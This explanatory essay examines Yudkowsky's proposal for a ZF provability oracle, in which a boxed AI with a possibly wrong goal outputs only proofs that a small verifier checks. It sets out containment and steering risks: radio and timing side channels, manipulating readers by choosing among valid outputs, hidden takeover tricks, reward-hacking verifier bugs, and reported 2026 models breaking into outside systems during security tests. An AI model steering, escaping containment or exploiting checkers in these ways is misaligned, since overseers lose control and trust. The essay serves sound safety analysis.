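# Trusting proofs from an AI whose utility function may be wrong

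## The proposal and the terms it uses

A provability oracle is a proposed arrangement for using an AI whose goals may be wrong. The AI outputs only mathematical proofs, a simple program checks each proof, and people learn only whether the check succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, at the end of an imagined conversation about how to make a question-answering machine safe. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He had in mind a machine far more intelligent than any person, but the underlying problem arises as soon as a machine can find proofs that its users could not have found.

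Suppose an AI with unknown goals gives its operators a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to millions of lines and the operators cannot follow it, but they check it with a short program of their own, which finds no faulty step. On the face of it, they can now trust that the hypothesis is true, because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it. They have learned much less about the rest of their situation. The AI chose this proof from all those the program would have accepted, and it could have provided none. Somebody will act on the result, and a goal that the operators would reject may have determined each of the AI's choices. Checking the proof's steps cannot show whether it did.

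### Goals and oracles

A utility function ranks outcomes, usually by giving each one a number, and the AI makes the choices that maximise that number. A chess program might give a win 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. When a move's result is uncertain, the program weights each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds them up. An attack that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses scores 0.6, and a certain draw scores 0.5, so the program attacks.

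The utility function is misspecified when it differs from what the designers meant. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, used the example of an AI whose training rewards human smiles. The designers want it to make people happy, but a tiny molecular smiley face may also count as a smile. Such a machine pursues the wrong ranking without malfunctioning.

An oracle is an AI that affects the world only through its answers to questions. An oracle for bridge designs could reply that a bridge will stand, but it could not build the bridge. The word has other uses. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that instantly solves some problem, possibly one that no program can solve. A reader raises this objection in a comment on *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital, the online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote his dialogue. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma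 and Hay, 2017) also describes a weaker sense, in which an oracle is a component that a larger AI system queries on a single subject, such as algebra.

### Proofs and checks

Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most of mathematics. One of them, the axiom of pairing, states that for any sets x and y there is a set whose members are exactly x and y. *Naming the largest number* (2018) calls the theory "allegedly capable of codifying all mathematical facts", but even if it is, a fact it codifies may not be provable from its axioms. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an example he found with Adam Yedidia, a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) with 7,918 states. If a certain stronger theory is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but nobody can prove this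 in ZFC, which is ZF plus the axiom of choice.

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Here is a simplified example in ZF. Line 1 is the axiom of pairing: for any sets x and y, there is a set whose members are exactly x and y. Line 2 takes y to be x, which gives a set whose members are exactly x and x. Line 3 drops the repetition: for every set x, there is a set whose only member is x. A real formal proof would need several more lines for the logic between lines 2 and 3, which is one reason such proofs are long. Ordinary mathematical papers leave steps like these to the reader. Sarma and Hay note that writing a proof for a machine to check is often harder than the most rigorous work on paper, because every step has to go back to formal axioms.

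The prover is the AI that searches for the proof and whose goal is in doubt. In the Riemann case it is the machine that wrote the millions of lines. (Mathematicians also use "theorem prover" for software that includes a checker of its own. That software is not the suspect here.)

The verifier is the simple program that accepts or rejects a proposed proof of a given theorem. For the three lines above, it would compare line 1 with its list of axioms, test whether lines 2 and 3 follow by its rules, and test whether line 3 is the statement that somebody asked about. Its verdict is a single bit. Write T for the theorem and P for whatever the prover sends:

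V(T, P) = 1 if P is a valid proof of T, and 0 if it is not.

An output scores 0 if it is an empty file, text that isn't a proof, a proof with even one wrong line, or a correct proof of a different theorem.

The arrangement depends on being able to check a proof with patience, even if finding it took genius or an enormous search. Solutions to other problems can also be easier to check than to find. One reader, in a comment beneath Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, considers the whole system equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver. A SAT solver is a program that searches for true and false values for the variables of a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Such a formula can express, for instance, whether a theorem has a proof of at most a million symbols. The person replying agrees but still prefers theorems, since most readers can more easily picture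 knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why.

### Where the oracle idea comes from

The name goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI safety appeared. The idea was already familiar in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in *Dreams of Friendliness* that somebody proposes it "every now and then". Its supporters typically added that a machine which only answers questions would need no goals at all. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that answering a hard question is a directed activity because the machine has to decide what information to gather, which lines of thought to pursue and which of all possible replies to give.

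Yudkowsky then considered a proposed repair in which the designers do give the machine a goal: to have no effect on the world except through its answers, with an infinite penalty for any other effect. But a running computer moves electrons and spins a disk, and these pull very slightly on everything outside the room. Every option therefore carries the same infinite penalty, so the machine has no basis for choosing among them. He argued that stating an oracle's goal correctly is itself a large problem of the kind the oracle was supposed to avoid, though he did not claim that nobody could build one.

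*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) was the first long academic treatment of the idea, and most of the safeguards in Yudkowsky's later dialogue have a counterpart in their work. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes them: a Faraday cage in a concrete bunker, virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, a reset after every question, and answers limited to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". He thought that none of these makes an oracle safe by itself, and he warned that the content of even such limited answers could push human development in particular directions.

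Armstrong nevertheless had a reason to prefer oracles, which he expected to be easier to specify correctly because the specification is much shorter. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an AI that acts by itself, but they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

### The conversation between Alice and Bob

Yudkowsky's dialogue dates from around 2015 to 2017, when, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, he and others wrote most of Arbital's material on AI. Arbital ended in 2017, and its public pages later moved to LessWrong. The dialogue's two speakers are Alice, who proposes designs, and Bob, who attacks them and speaks for MIRI.

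Alice begins with the common-sense proposal to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, because it sounds far safer than one that acts. Bob replies that the design is only as safe as its goal. If the designers get the goal wrong, the machine will aim at something besides answering, and "not doing anything except answering questions" is hard to define formally. He adds that an oracle gives up much of what a genie, an AI that carries out instructions in the world, could do. A genie might build nanotechnology and protect people from other AIs, at least for a time. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act, meaning a use of AI that by itself greatly lowers the danger from later AI systems. If an oracle is only 0.01 per cent safer than a genie, or 99.9 per cent as difficult to build, Bob thinks the trade is a bad one. And an oracle that prints the code for a genie is as useful as the genie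 but no easier to build safely.

Alice responds by sealing the machine in a chamber on the Moon, with no robots or arms and only a radio link for its answers. Bob doubts that people can list everything a vastly more intelligent machine might try. He points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in the machine's transistors. Alice then adds three layers of simulation around the AI and tells it nothing about its hardware. She asks whether it could really end the world by very slightly disturbing some radio waves.

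The finished part of the dialogue ends at that question. After the notes "finish the conversation" and "Work in progress", the rest is a sketch in short lines, and Bob often names an objection without arguing for it.

In the sketch, after discussing the walls, Bob objects that the AI could manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice says she will not tell the AI that humans exist, but Bob expects it to work out a good deal from its own code. Alice then limits the answer to a few bits. Bob points out that the time at which an answer arrives can also carry information, so Alice says she will control the timing too. Bob then asks what anybody could do with a few bits that would be of any interest.

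Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world out of its trouble with AI, a question it can answer with one bit. Bob asks why anyone should believe the bit. Alice's one-line defence is apparently that the AI cannot cooperate with AIs that do not exist yet, but can make deals with people, who keep their word. Bob answers with the phrase "cognitive uncontainability". *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) applies the term to an agent whose possible strategies people cannot all hold in their minds. A novice cannot predict a strong chess program's moves, but can be sure that it will not knock the board over. People have no such assurance in the wider world, where a winning strategy may rely on facts they do not know. For example, someone from the eleventh century would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house.

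Bob insists that the AI can coordinate with later AIs. He says a proof of this exists but doesn't cite it. He concludes that if the utility function is wrong, any answer might be steering, meaning that the AI chose it from the permitted outputs for its effect on the future.

So Alice stops asking for anything she would have to take on trust. The AI will output proofs in ZF of predetermined theorems, statements that people chose before it produced any output. The proofs go into a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel. Arbital's *Pivotal act* retells the example without the thermite, and each proof is discarded once the verifier has checked it. No human reads the proofs in either version.

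Bob concedes that "this complete system might actually work" but calls it useless. Alice proposes asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable in ZF, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. She suggests the system could bring two hundred years of mathematical progress, which he regards as one more contribution to a large pool. (Arbital similarly lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a cure for cancer as events that are not pivotal.) Bob says his own field would be a week or a month further along if it had always had the machine, because most of the field's work is thinking up theorems.

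Alice's last offer, prompted by that remark, is to let the AI suggest the theorems. It might show researchers the form of a tiling agent, an AI that can build successors that share its goals. Bob objects more sharply than before. An AI that outlines a framework for building AIs and proves something about it again has a rich output channel, and he fears that it would include a hidden trick that lets it take over.

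The sketch closes with advice to designers to spell out how a restricted AI is supposed to save the world, because the details will often show that the plan is either unsafe or useless. A later post, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, takes up that challenge by looking for a pivotal use of a boxed AI that solves mathematically specified problems.

### The parts of the system

The system that Bob accepts, together with the extension that he refuses, has these parts, in the order in which its users would have to question them:

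1. The goal: the utility function, possibly misspecified, by which the prover chooses its output.
2. The verifier: the program that checks the proof, with its axioms, its rules and the theorem as people have written it down.
3. The text of the proof: everything in an accepted proof beyond the fact that it is valid.
4. The missing proof: a verdict of 0, which may mean that no proof exists, that the prover failed to find one, or that it withheld one.
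5. The use of the result: what people do once they know the verdict.
6. The choice of theorems: who decides which statements the prover works on, and when.

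## How a wrong goal acts through true answers

Bob's worry that any answer might be steering can sound like a general distrust of clever machines. But it rests on four premises, and anyone who rejects it has to find a false one among them:

1. The prover's utility function may differ from the one its designers meant.
2. The prover can foresee some of the effects of its outputs.
3. The verifier would accept more than one output for the question at hand.
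4. Among those outputs, the prover sends the one whose expected effects rank highest by its own utility function.

If all four hold, an answer can be true and still have been selected by a wrong goal. Similarly, a newspaper editor who prints nothing false can influence an election by choosing which true stories to run. A fact-checker who goes through every page will find no error, and neither will the verifier checking the AI's proofs.

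In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a genie that is cleverer than all human scientists together and wants to destroy civilisation. The genie is trapped in a bottle, and its messages can leave only through a filter. One comment on the post describes the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". These degrees of freedom are anything that could change while the message stayed correct, such as the order of a proof's lines or the method it uses.

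### The set of accepted outputs

Write A(q) for the set of outputs that the verifier would let through for question q, and U for the prover's utility function. E[U | m] is the utility the prover expects if it sends output m. The prover then sends

m* = the m in A(q) for which E[U | m] is highest.

Suppose the question is a theorem and the verifier would accept only three proofs. The first is short and uses familiar methods. The second also uses familiar methods but is long. The third goes through an intermediate result that would also help people break a common form of encryption. The designers would like the first proof best and the third least. A prover whose goal benefits from broken encryption might score the three at 2, 2 and 9, so it sends the third. The verifier returns 1, as it would have for either of the others, and the theorem is true.

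If A(q) has only one member and the prover cannot stay silent, U makes no difference, because that member ranks first under every utility function. A hostile prover and a benevolent one therefore send the same message. Christiano relies on this when he releases the AI's whole message, but only after adding enough constraints that the AI can think of only one message that passes. A prover that could stay silent would have a second option even when only one proof exists. Sending junk that the verifier rejects is equivalent to staying silent.

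Christiano's phrase "can think of" also implies that the prover's ability matters. Even if a trillion proofs are acceptable, a prover that can find only one of them has no choice to make. A stronger prover can find more members of A(q) and better predict what each would lead to, so the improvements that make it useful also give a wrong goal more influence over which one it returns.

### How much harm a choice can add

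Let N be the number of outputs in A(q), and let h(m) be the probability that output m leads to harm, meaning whatever outcome the operators most want to avoid. If a lottery picked the output, with equal chances for each, the probability of harm would be the average:

R = (1/N) × (the sum of h(m) over all m in A(q)).

The sum is therefore N × R. None of its terms is negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum. Whichever output the prover picks,

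h(m*) ≤ N × R.

A prover that chooses among N accepted outputs can therefore make harm at most N times as likely as a random draw would. The derivation assumes nothing about U, so this limit holds however wrong U is. The prover reaches the limit when only one of the N outputs could cause harm and it picks that one.

Suppose a long proof has forty places where two neighbouring lines could go in either order without affecting its validity. This gives 2^40 versions, or about 1.1 trillion. Suppose also that one version in a million is sure to do harm, for whatever reason, and that the rest are harmless. A version picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm. But about 1.1 million versions are harmful, and a hostile prover that can recognise one of them can do harm every time by choosing it.

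The bound allows a rise of 1.1 trillion times, but the actual rise stops at a million times because a probability cannot exceed 1. For the bound to guarantee that the risk from a hostile choice stays below one in a thousand, the random risk R would have to be below one in a quadrillion (10^15). The operators could not establish that by testing. Even if they drew a million versions at random and found nothing wrong with any of them, they would still know almost nothing about the one that a hostile prover would send.

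A wrong goal need not be hostile. A prover whose only goal is brevity would send the shortest version, and the operators would be no worse off than with the lottery unless short proofs happen to be the dangerous ones. The bound covers the worst case, which matters because nobody knows which wrong goal the prover has.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proved a closely related result about a design she called a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by utility and picks at random from the top few per cent of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might plausibly take, instead of always taking the best. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from picking from the top 10 per cent is at most 10 times that of following the trusted distribution, and from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times. With N equally likely outputs, the top 1/N is a single output,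 so the quantilizer becomes an ordinary maximiser and the limit is N times.

*when to use quantilization*, a later discussion of Taylor's results, explains why it would not be enough for the designers to tell the prover to favour ordinary-looking proofs. An agent that weighs utility against how usual an action is still tends to settle on one action, and that action may carry all the hidden harm. Only real randomness spreads the risk, but the designers would have to build it in correctly, and they are using a verifier because they doubt that they built the goal correctly.

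### One bit between two policies

Alice's question about which of two policies is better has two possible answers, so N is 2 and a hostile answer can at most double the risk of disaster from choosing by coin toss. If one policy leads to disaster with probability 30 per cent and the other with probability 10 per cent, the risk is 20 per cent with a coin toss and 30 per cent with a hostile answer, which is one and a half times as much. The risk doubles only if the better policy has no chance of disaster.

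A factor of two sounds mild, but the risk it multiplies may be large. Alice wanted to ask how to get the world out of its trouble with AI, and few people would settle that by tossing a coin. They would use their own judgement, which changes the sum. Suppose that without the machine they would choose the safe policy 99 times in 100 and the disastrous one once. A hostile answer that they follow makes disaster certain, a hundredfold increase. In general, if people would have picked output m* with probability p(m*), and R now stands for the risk under their own judgement, then

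h(m*) ≤ R / p(m*).

If the chances are equal, p(m*) is 1/N, which gives the earlier bound again. The machine is most dangerous where it can get people to do something they would otherwise almost never have done.

The limit doubles with each yes-or-no question. Ten answers form 1,024 possible sequences, so a hostile prover can make the whole series up to 1,024 times as dangerous as ten coin tosses. Forty answers form as many sequences as the forty free choices in the long proof. An operator who judges each answer separately and finds each one tolerable may miss this growth. MIRI reports that quantilizers have a similar weakness in repeated games.

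The verdict on a theorem is also one bit, but the prover has less control over it. Nothing checks the prover's answer about two policies, so it can name either one, truthfully or not. With a theorem, it can get a verdict of 1 only by supplying a valid proof. If the operators also destroy the proof unread, nobody learns which of the 1.1 trillion versions the prover chose, so it can affect the outcome only by choosing whether to supply a proof.

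### Strategies that people would not recognise

Even if people do read the AI's outputs, Bob's objection about cognitive uncontainability gives a reason to doubt that they could spot a harmful one. This applies especially to what Yudkowsky calls strong uncontainability, where the agent also knows facts that people lack and can use them in strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful, as in the air conditioner sketch. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that people may then be unable to set a low upper limit on how far the AI could succeed.

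In the notation above, ordinary uncontainability means that people cannot list the members of A(q). Under strong uncontainability, they might have the complete list and still get h(m) wrong, because they would not know what each output does.

This applies less obviously to a system as narrow as a theorem prover. Yudkowsky allows that people can contain a superior intelligence in a small enough domain. For example, even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against somebody who knows the basic strategy. According to the entry *rich domain*, containment becomes doubtful when the space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and the known rules do not let them place firm limits on what can happen.

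Proof search meets only the condition about size. Nobody can survey all proofs of a million lines, and a prover might succeed by a route that no mathematician would have thought promising. But the rules of inference are completely known, and no amount of ingenuity can make an invalid step valid. Within mathematics, then, an unexpected route is harmless because the proof is still valid.

The limit does not cover what happens once the proof leaves the machine. *rich domain* arranges its examples in a sequence, from "logical" noughts and crosses, chess and go, through real-world noughts and crosses, to the human brain, the internet and the real world. Even real-world noughts and crosses comes after logical go, because a real game includes the opponent and the hardware as well as the moves. Yudkowsky makes the same reservation about his perfect player, which people can contain only if it cannot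 use its transistors as a radio to reach the world outside the game. A prover whose proofs people read is playing a logical game and also sending messages to human brains.

Christiano thinks that limiting the genie to a single bit removes most of the difficulty, because people can explicitly consider everything it can do. They can list both outputs, but for Alice's policy question they would also have to know what each policy would lead to, and if they knew that, they would not need to ask. Strong uncontainability can therefore hold even when N is 2. Bob was right to raise it against the policy question, but it is a much weaker objection to a bare verdict on a theorem that people chose themselves.

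### Whether present systems have a goal to act on

A sceptic can accept this mathematics and still deny that an AI has a utility function. The formula for m* assumes a stable ranking of outcomes, and today's large language models, the systems behind most chatbots, were not built with one. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six such models for numerical judgements that an AI shopping assistant might use, such as how much a customer would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel. They found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. These judgements were about a customer's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about any goals the models themselves may have.

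Other researchers have found models' choices to be more consistent. According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues showed in 2025 that a utility function fits the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this kind of measurement on seven models. They had each model choose many times between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to its choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

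Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the rankings affected the models' work. They asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the task and low in the other. A panel of other language models compared the texts without seeing the promised outcome, and preferred the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply telling the models to work hard produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time. The models had consistent preferences but apparently made no extra effort to satisfy them.

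But the same researchers also found that when winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written without such a prize at stake. The researchers chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the result isn't evidence of a secret goal. Still, the models wrote differently because of what their texts would bring about, and steering requires that behaviour.

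Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through mistakes. They put the same task to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model has high bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, as a system with a wrong goal would, and high variance if its wrong answers are scattered. Variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Within one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers expect future AIs to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal.

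This is a serious objection to the idea of a single-minded prover, although the commercial models in the study date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them. The method also cannot detect a harmful choice among right answers, because it measures departures from a known right answer and every member of A(q) is right. A prover that always sent the harmful version of a valid proof would have no error, and so neither bias nor variance.

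The argument only needs the prover to rank the accepted outputs for a single question some of the time, so the prover need not be consistent in everything. Suppose that it makes a hostile choice in one case out of a hundred and otherwise picks at random. With the long proof, the chance of harm is then about 1 per cent, or ten thousand times that of the lottery. With a one-bit answer, the same prover raises the risk by at most 1 per cent of what it would be with a coin toss. Incoherence therefore gives very little protection when the prover has a trillion options, though it gives real protection when there are only a few.

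In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published reports of models that sometimes went well beyond their assigned task. In several cases, the models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. These cases support the premise that a model may pursue something other than what its developers intended, but they do not establish that it has a stable ranking of outcomes that would also guide which proof it chooses.

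### A prover that knows only mathematics

A prover with a wrong goal can steer events through its outputs only if it can predict their effects. If it has only ever seen axioms and verdicts, it may not have learned that anyone reads its proofs.

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed creating some chess advisers built to help the player win and others built to make the player lose. The player does not know which kind is giving the advice. A hostile adviser cannot recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening, so it has to find moves that look good but fail several moves later. The rules of chess don't determine which moves look good to a person. AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules, by playing against itself, and Miller and colleagues argue that such a program would need to play against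 people, or have records of human games, to learn what people find difficult.

Similarly, the verifier treats all valid proofs of a theorem the same. Whether a proof would mislead a reader, or lead a laboratory to try something dangerous, depends on the reader and the laboratory. A prover trained only on the verifier's verdicts would have no obvious way to learn which proofs would do this. It would still choose according to its goal, but its choice would resemble the lottery with respect to harm.

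The defence depends on how the designers made the prover. If they started from a language model, it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and may know its readers well. A prover without that background could still learn about them. Miller and colleagues mention a customised AlphaZero that had some success in predicting when human players would make a serious mistake. Bob expected the machine to work out a lot about people from its own code, and the questions it receives offer further clues. A prover that receives a hundred theorems in a row about AIs that build other AIs has some evidence of who is asking and what they plan to do next.

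## What the verifier establishes

A prover's output has to pass the verifier, which only compares strings of symbols, regardless of who wrote them. Anything the prover has learned about its readers therefore doesn't help its output pass.

### A five-line proof

The statement A → A means "if A, then A", where A can be any statement. For example, if it is raining, then it is raining. This is obvious, but a program that accepts only axioms and fixed steps still requires a proof. A complete formal proof takes five lines.

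The proof uses two logical axioms, K and S. Each is a pattern, and any statement may stand in place of the letters P, Q and R:

K: P → (Q → P)

S: (P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R))

It also uses one rule, which logicians call modus ponens: from P and P → Q, infer Q.

| Line | Statement | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)) | Axiom S |
| 2 | A → ((A → A) → A) | Axiom K |
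| 3 | (A → (A → A)) → (A → A) | Rule, from lines 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A → (A → A) | Axiom K |
| 5 | A → A | Rule, from lines 4 and 3 |

The verifier compares line 1 with axiom S and finds that every symbol matches if P is A, Q is A → A, and R is A. Line 2 matches axiom K if P is A and Q is A → A. For line 3, the verifier looks up lines 2 and 1. Line 1 consists of line 2, an arrow and line 3, so the rule allows line 3. Line 4 matches axiom K with A for both letters. Line 3 consists of line 4, an arrow and A → A, so the rule allows line 5. The verifier then compares line 5 with the theorem people asked about, finds them identical and returns 1.

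If line 4 had been A → (A → B), it would not have matched axiom K, which has the same statement at both ends. The program would then have returned 0, even if every other line were valid. The program never uses the meaning of A.

### Checking and searching

Each line needs one comparison, either with an axiom or with two earlier lines, and the reason beside it tells the program where to look. A proof that is twice as long therefore takes about twice as long to check. (This is only roughly true in practice, because some proof languages allow a short step that needs a long calculation.)

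Finding the proof can be far harder than checking it. The five statements contain 67 symbols of four kinds: the letter, the arrow and the two brackets. There are 4^67 strings of that length, or about 2 × 10^40. A program that tried a billion of them every second would need about 7 × 10^23 years, or about fifty trillion times the age of the universe. According to a comment on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, checking a proof of n bits takes time proportional to n, but trying every possible proof up to that length takes time proportional to n × 2^n. Each extra bit therefore slightly more than doubles the search time.

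Nobody searches this way. A logic student can find the five lines in a few minutes by working backwards from the theorem. But no known method is fast for every theorem with a reasonably short proof. Whether one exists is a form of the P versus NP problem, the best-known open question in computer science.

### The kernel

Most recent work on AI and formal proof uses Lean, a proof assistant. This is software in which people or AIs write formal proofs and have a program check them. Lean's conveniences include short commands that fill in routine steps and a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. These tools may be complicated and full of mistakes, but whatever they produce has to end up as a complete proof in Lean's basic language, and a small core program called the kernel checks that proof. If every proof goes through the kernel and the kernel is correct, a mistake elsewhere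 cannot make Lean accept a false statement as a theorem.

Lean is based on a type theory rather than ZF. Every object belongs to a type, such as "whole number", and there are three standard additional axioms, one of them a version of the axiom of choice. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, counts a problem as solved only if the kernel accepts a proof that uses no axioms beyond these.

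Many statements in the collection come from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed more than a thousand problems. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) shows how the kernel catches mistakes that people miss. ChatGPT had drafted a proof that needed a function to send different inputs to different outputs, but the function it proposed sent some different inputs to the same output. Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, replaced it with one that worked while translating the argument into Lean. The mathematicians noticed the gap only after the formal proof was finished, and had to translate the Lean version back into ordinary language to see how Aristotle had fixed it.

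In 2026, mathematicians were in much the same position as the operators with the Riemann proof. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open conjectures and accepted only formal proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of them within the budget and three more in further attempts. One of these was Erdős's 1931 conjecture about sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two different selections have the same total, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and the AI disproved it. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that the proofs are correct, but say nobody has yet properly "digested" them.

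### Gödel's theorem

One reader of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* argued that no filter of this kind could be secure because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some messages will always make the filter behave unexpectedly, and a clever AI will find them. Several people replied that the reader was confusing finding a proof with checking one.

Kurt Gödel's theorem, in its usual modern form, applies to any consistent system of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Each such system has a statement G that it can neither prove nor refute. The verifier will return 0 for G whatever file people send with it. It always finishes, because it stops at the file's last line. A different program that searches for a proof of G might run for ever.

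Gödel's argument relies on proof checking. He could translate "P is a valid proof of T" into a statement about whole numbers only because checking a proof is a mechanical procedure. One of the replies points out that the theorem assumes a program that checks proofs correctly.

Because of incompleteness, some questions have no answer that a verifier could accept. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this may be true of a conjecture in their set. No AI could then prove either the conjecture or its negation, but the verifier would still reject every faulty attempt.

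### What a verdict of 1 assumes

A verdict of 1 establishes the theorem people intended only if the axioms are consistent, the kernel applies the rules correctly, the compiler and hardware run the kernel as its programmers wrote it, and the formal statement matches that theorem.

Consistency matters because if the axioms imply both A and not-A, anyone can use the ordinary rules of logic to prove any statement, including false ones. Mathematicians have used ZF for about a century without finding a contradiction. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so people have to accept ZF's consistency on other grounds. One participant in the 2010 discussion was "OK risking the universe" on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, a much weaker system than ZF that deals only with whole numbers.

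For some theorems, people only need to assume that the axioms are consistent. Suppose a theorem says that every whole number passes a certain mechanical test. If it were false, some number would fail, and the axioms could prove that by direct calculation, so axioms that also proved the theorem would be inconsistent. Mathematicians have restated the Riemann hypothesis in this form. But consistent axioms could in principle prove that a program eventually stops even though it runs forever. For that kind of theorem, people have to assume that what the axioms imply about whole numbers is true.

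The same discussion included a rough estimate of the chance that a checker is faulty. One participant first put the error rate of very good software at one per million lines, then corrected this to one per 10,000. At the corrected rate, a 1,000-line checker has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing a mistake. Most such mistakes would never matter to a human mathematician, who would have to stumble on a faulty proof that the checker wrongly accepts, but they could matter to a prover that is looking for them.

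Compilers have bugs too, and hardware occasionally flips a stored bit. Operators can guard against these chance errors by repeating the check on different machines with different compilers, since the same error is unlikely to occur twice.

### Faults in proof assistants

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong essay from early 2026, argues that proof assistants are less dependable than their reputation suggests when a proof's author is trying to deceive them. One piece of evidence comes from the proof assistant Agda, whose developers keep a public list of reported faults that would let someone prove a contradiction. At the time of the essay, the list had 74 closed reports and 9 open ones. Lean has also had a fault that affected the soundness of its checks, which *Formal Conjectures* describes as fixed.

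The essay's main concern is that AI systems already tend to "reward hack", which means earning the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. A prover could do this without any hostile plan. If its training rewarded verdicts of 1, exploiting a fault in the verifier would earn the same reward as finding a proof, and the fault might be much easier to find. People have used proof assistants for decades without much trouble, but most of those users wanted their proofs to be right.

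A commenter on the essay argues that Lean has weaknesses because its developers put their effort into other priorities, and that nothing fundamental prevents them from fixing these weaknesses. The commenter knows of no holes in the kernel itself. The essay doesn't treat the problem as hopeless either, and its preferred remedy includes hardened proof-checking cores.

Lean's developers maintain a tool called Comparator, which they designed to withstand submitters who actively try to cheat. Users supply their own statement of the theorem along with the untrusted submission. Comparator processes both in isolation from the rest of the machine, checks that the submission proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. *FrontierMath Erdős* relies on Comparator, and *Formal Conjectures* recommends both it and a similar tool called SafeVerify. Adamczewski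 and Bloom say their trust now rests on the kernel, Comparator and the software that isolates it.

A second kernel by different programmers would reduce the risk further. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of containing a fault, both would be faulty one time in a hundred, and even then a single false proof would have to get past both. The gain would disappear if both teams misunderstood the same rule.

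Yudkowsky's verifier could be much simpler than Lean, and so easier to trust, because it needs none of Lean's conveniences. But it would also lack a library like Mathlib, so people would have to build every definition in their theorem out of sets, which would make the theorem harder to write correctly.

### Proving the wrong statement

The verifier has the formal statement but not what people meant by it. Erdős problem 728 shows how much the two can differ, with numbers small enough to check by hand.

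The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In an early Lean version, the task was to decide whether, for all positive numbers ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n that satisfy this condition, with n positive, a and b both larger than εn, and a + b larger than n + C log n. The values a = 1, b = 2 and n = 1 satisfy the divisibility condition because both products equal 2. Since log 1 is 0, the last condition only requires 3 to be larger than 1. This example works for every C and every ε below 1, and similar ones cover larger ε. Mathematicians would therefore have learned nothing they wanted to know from a proof of this version.

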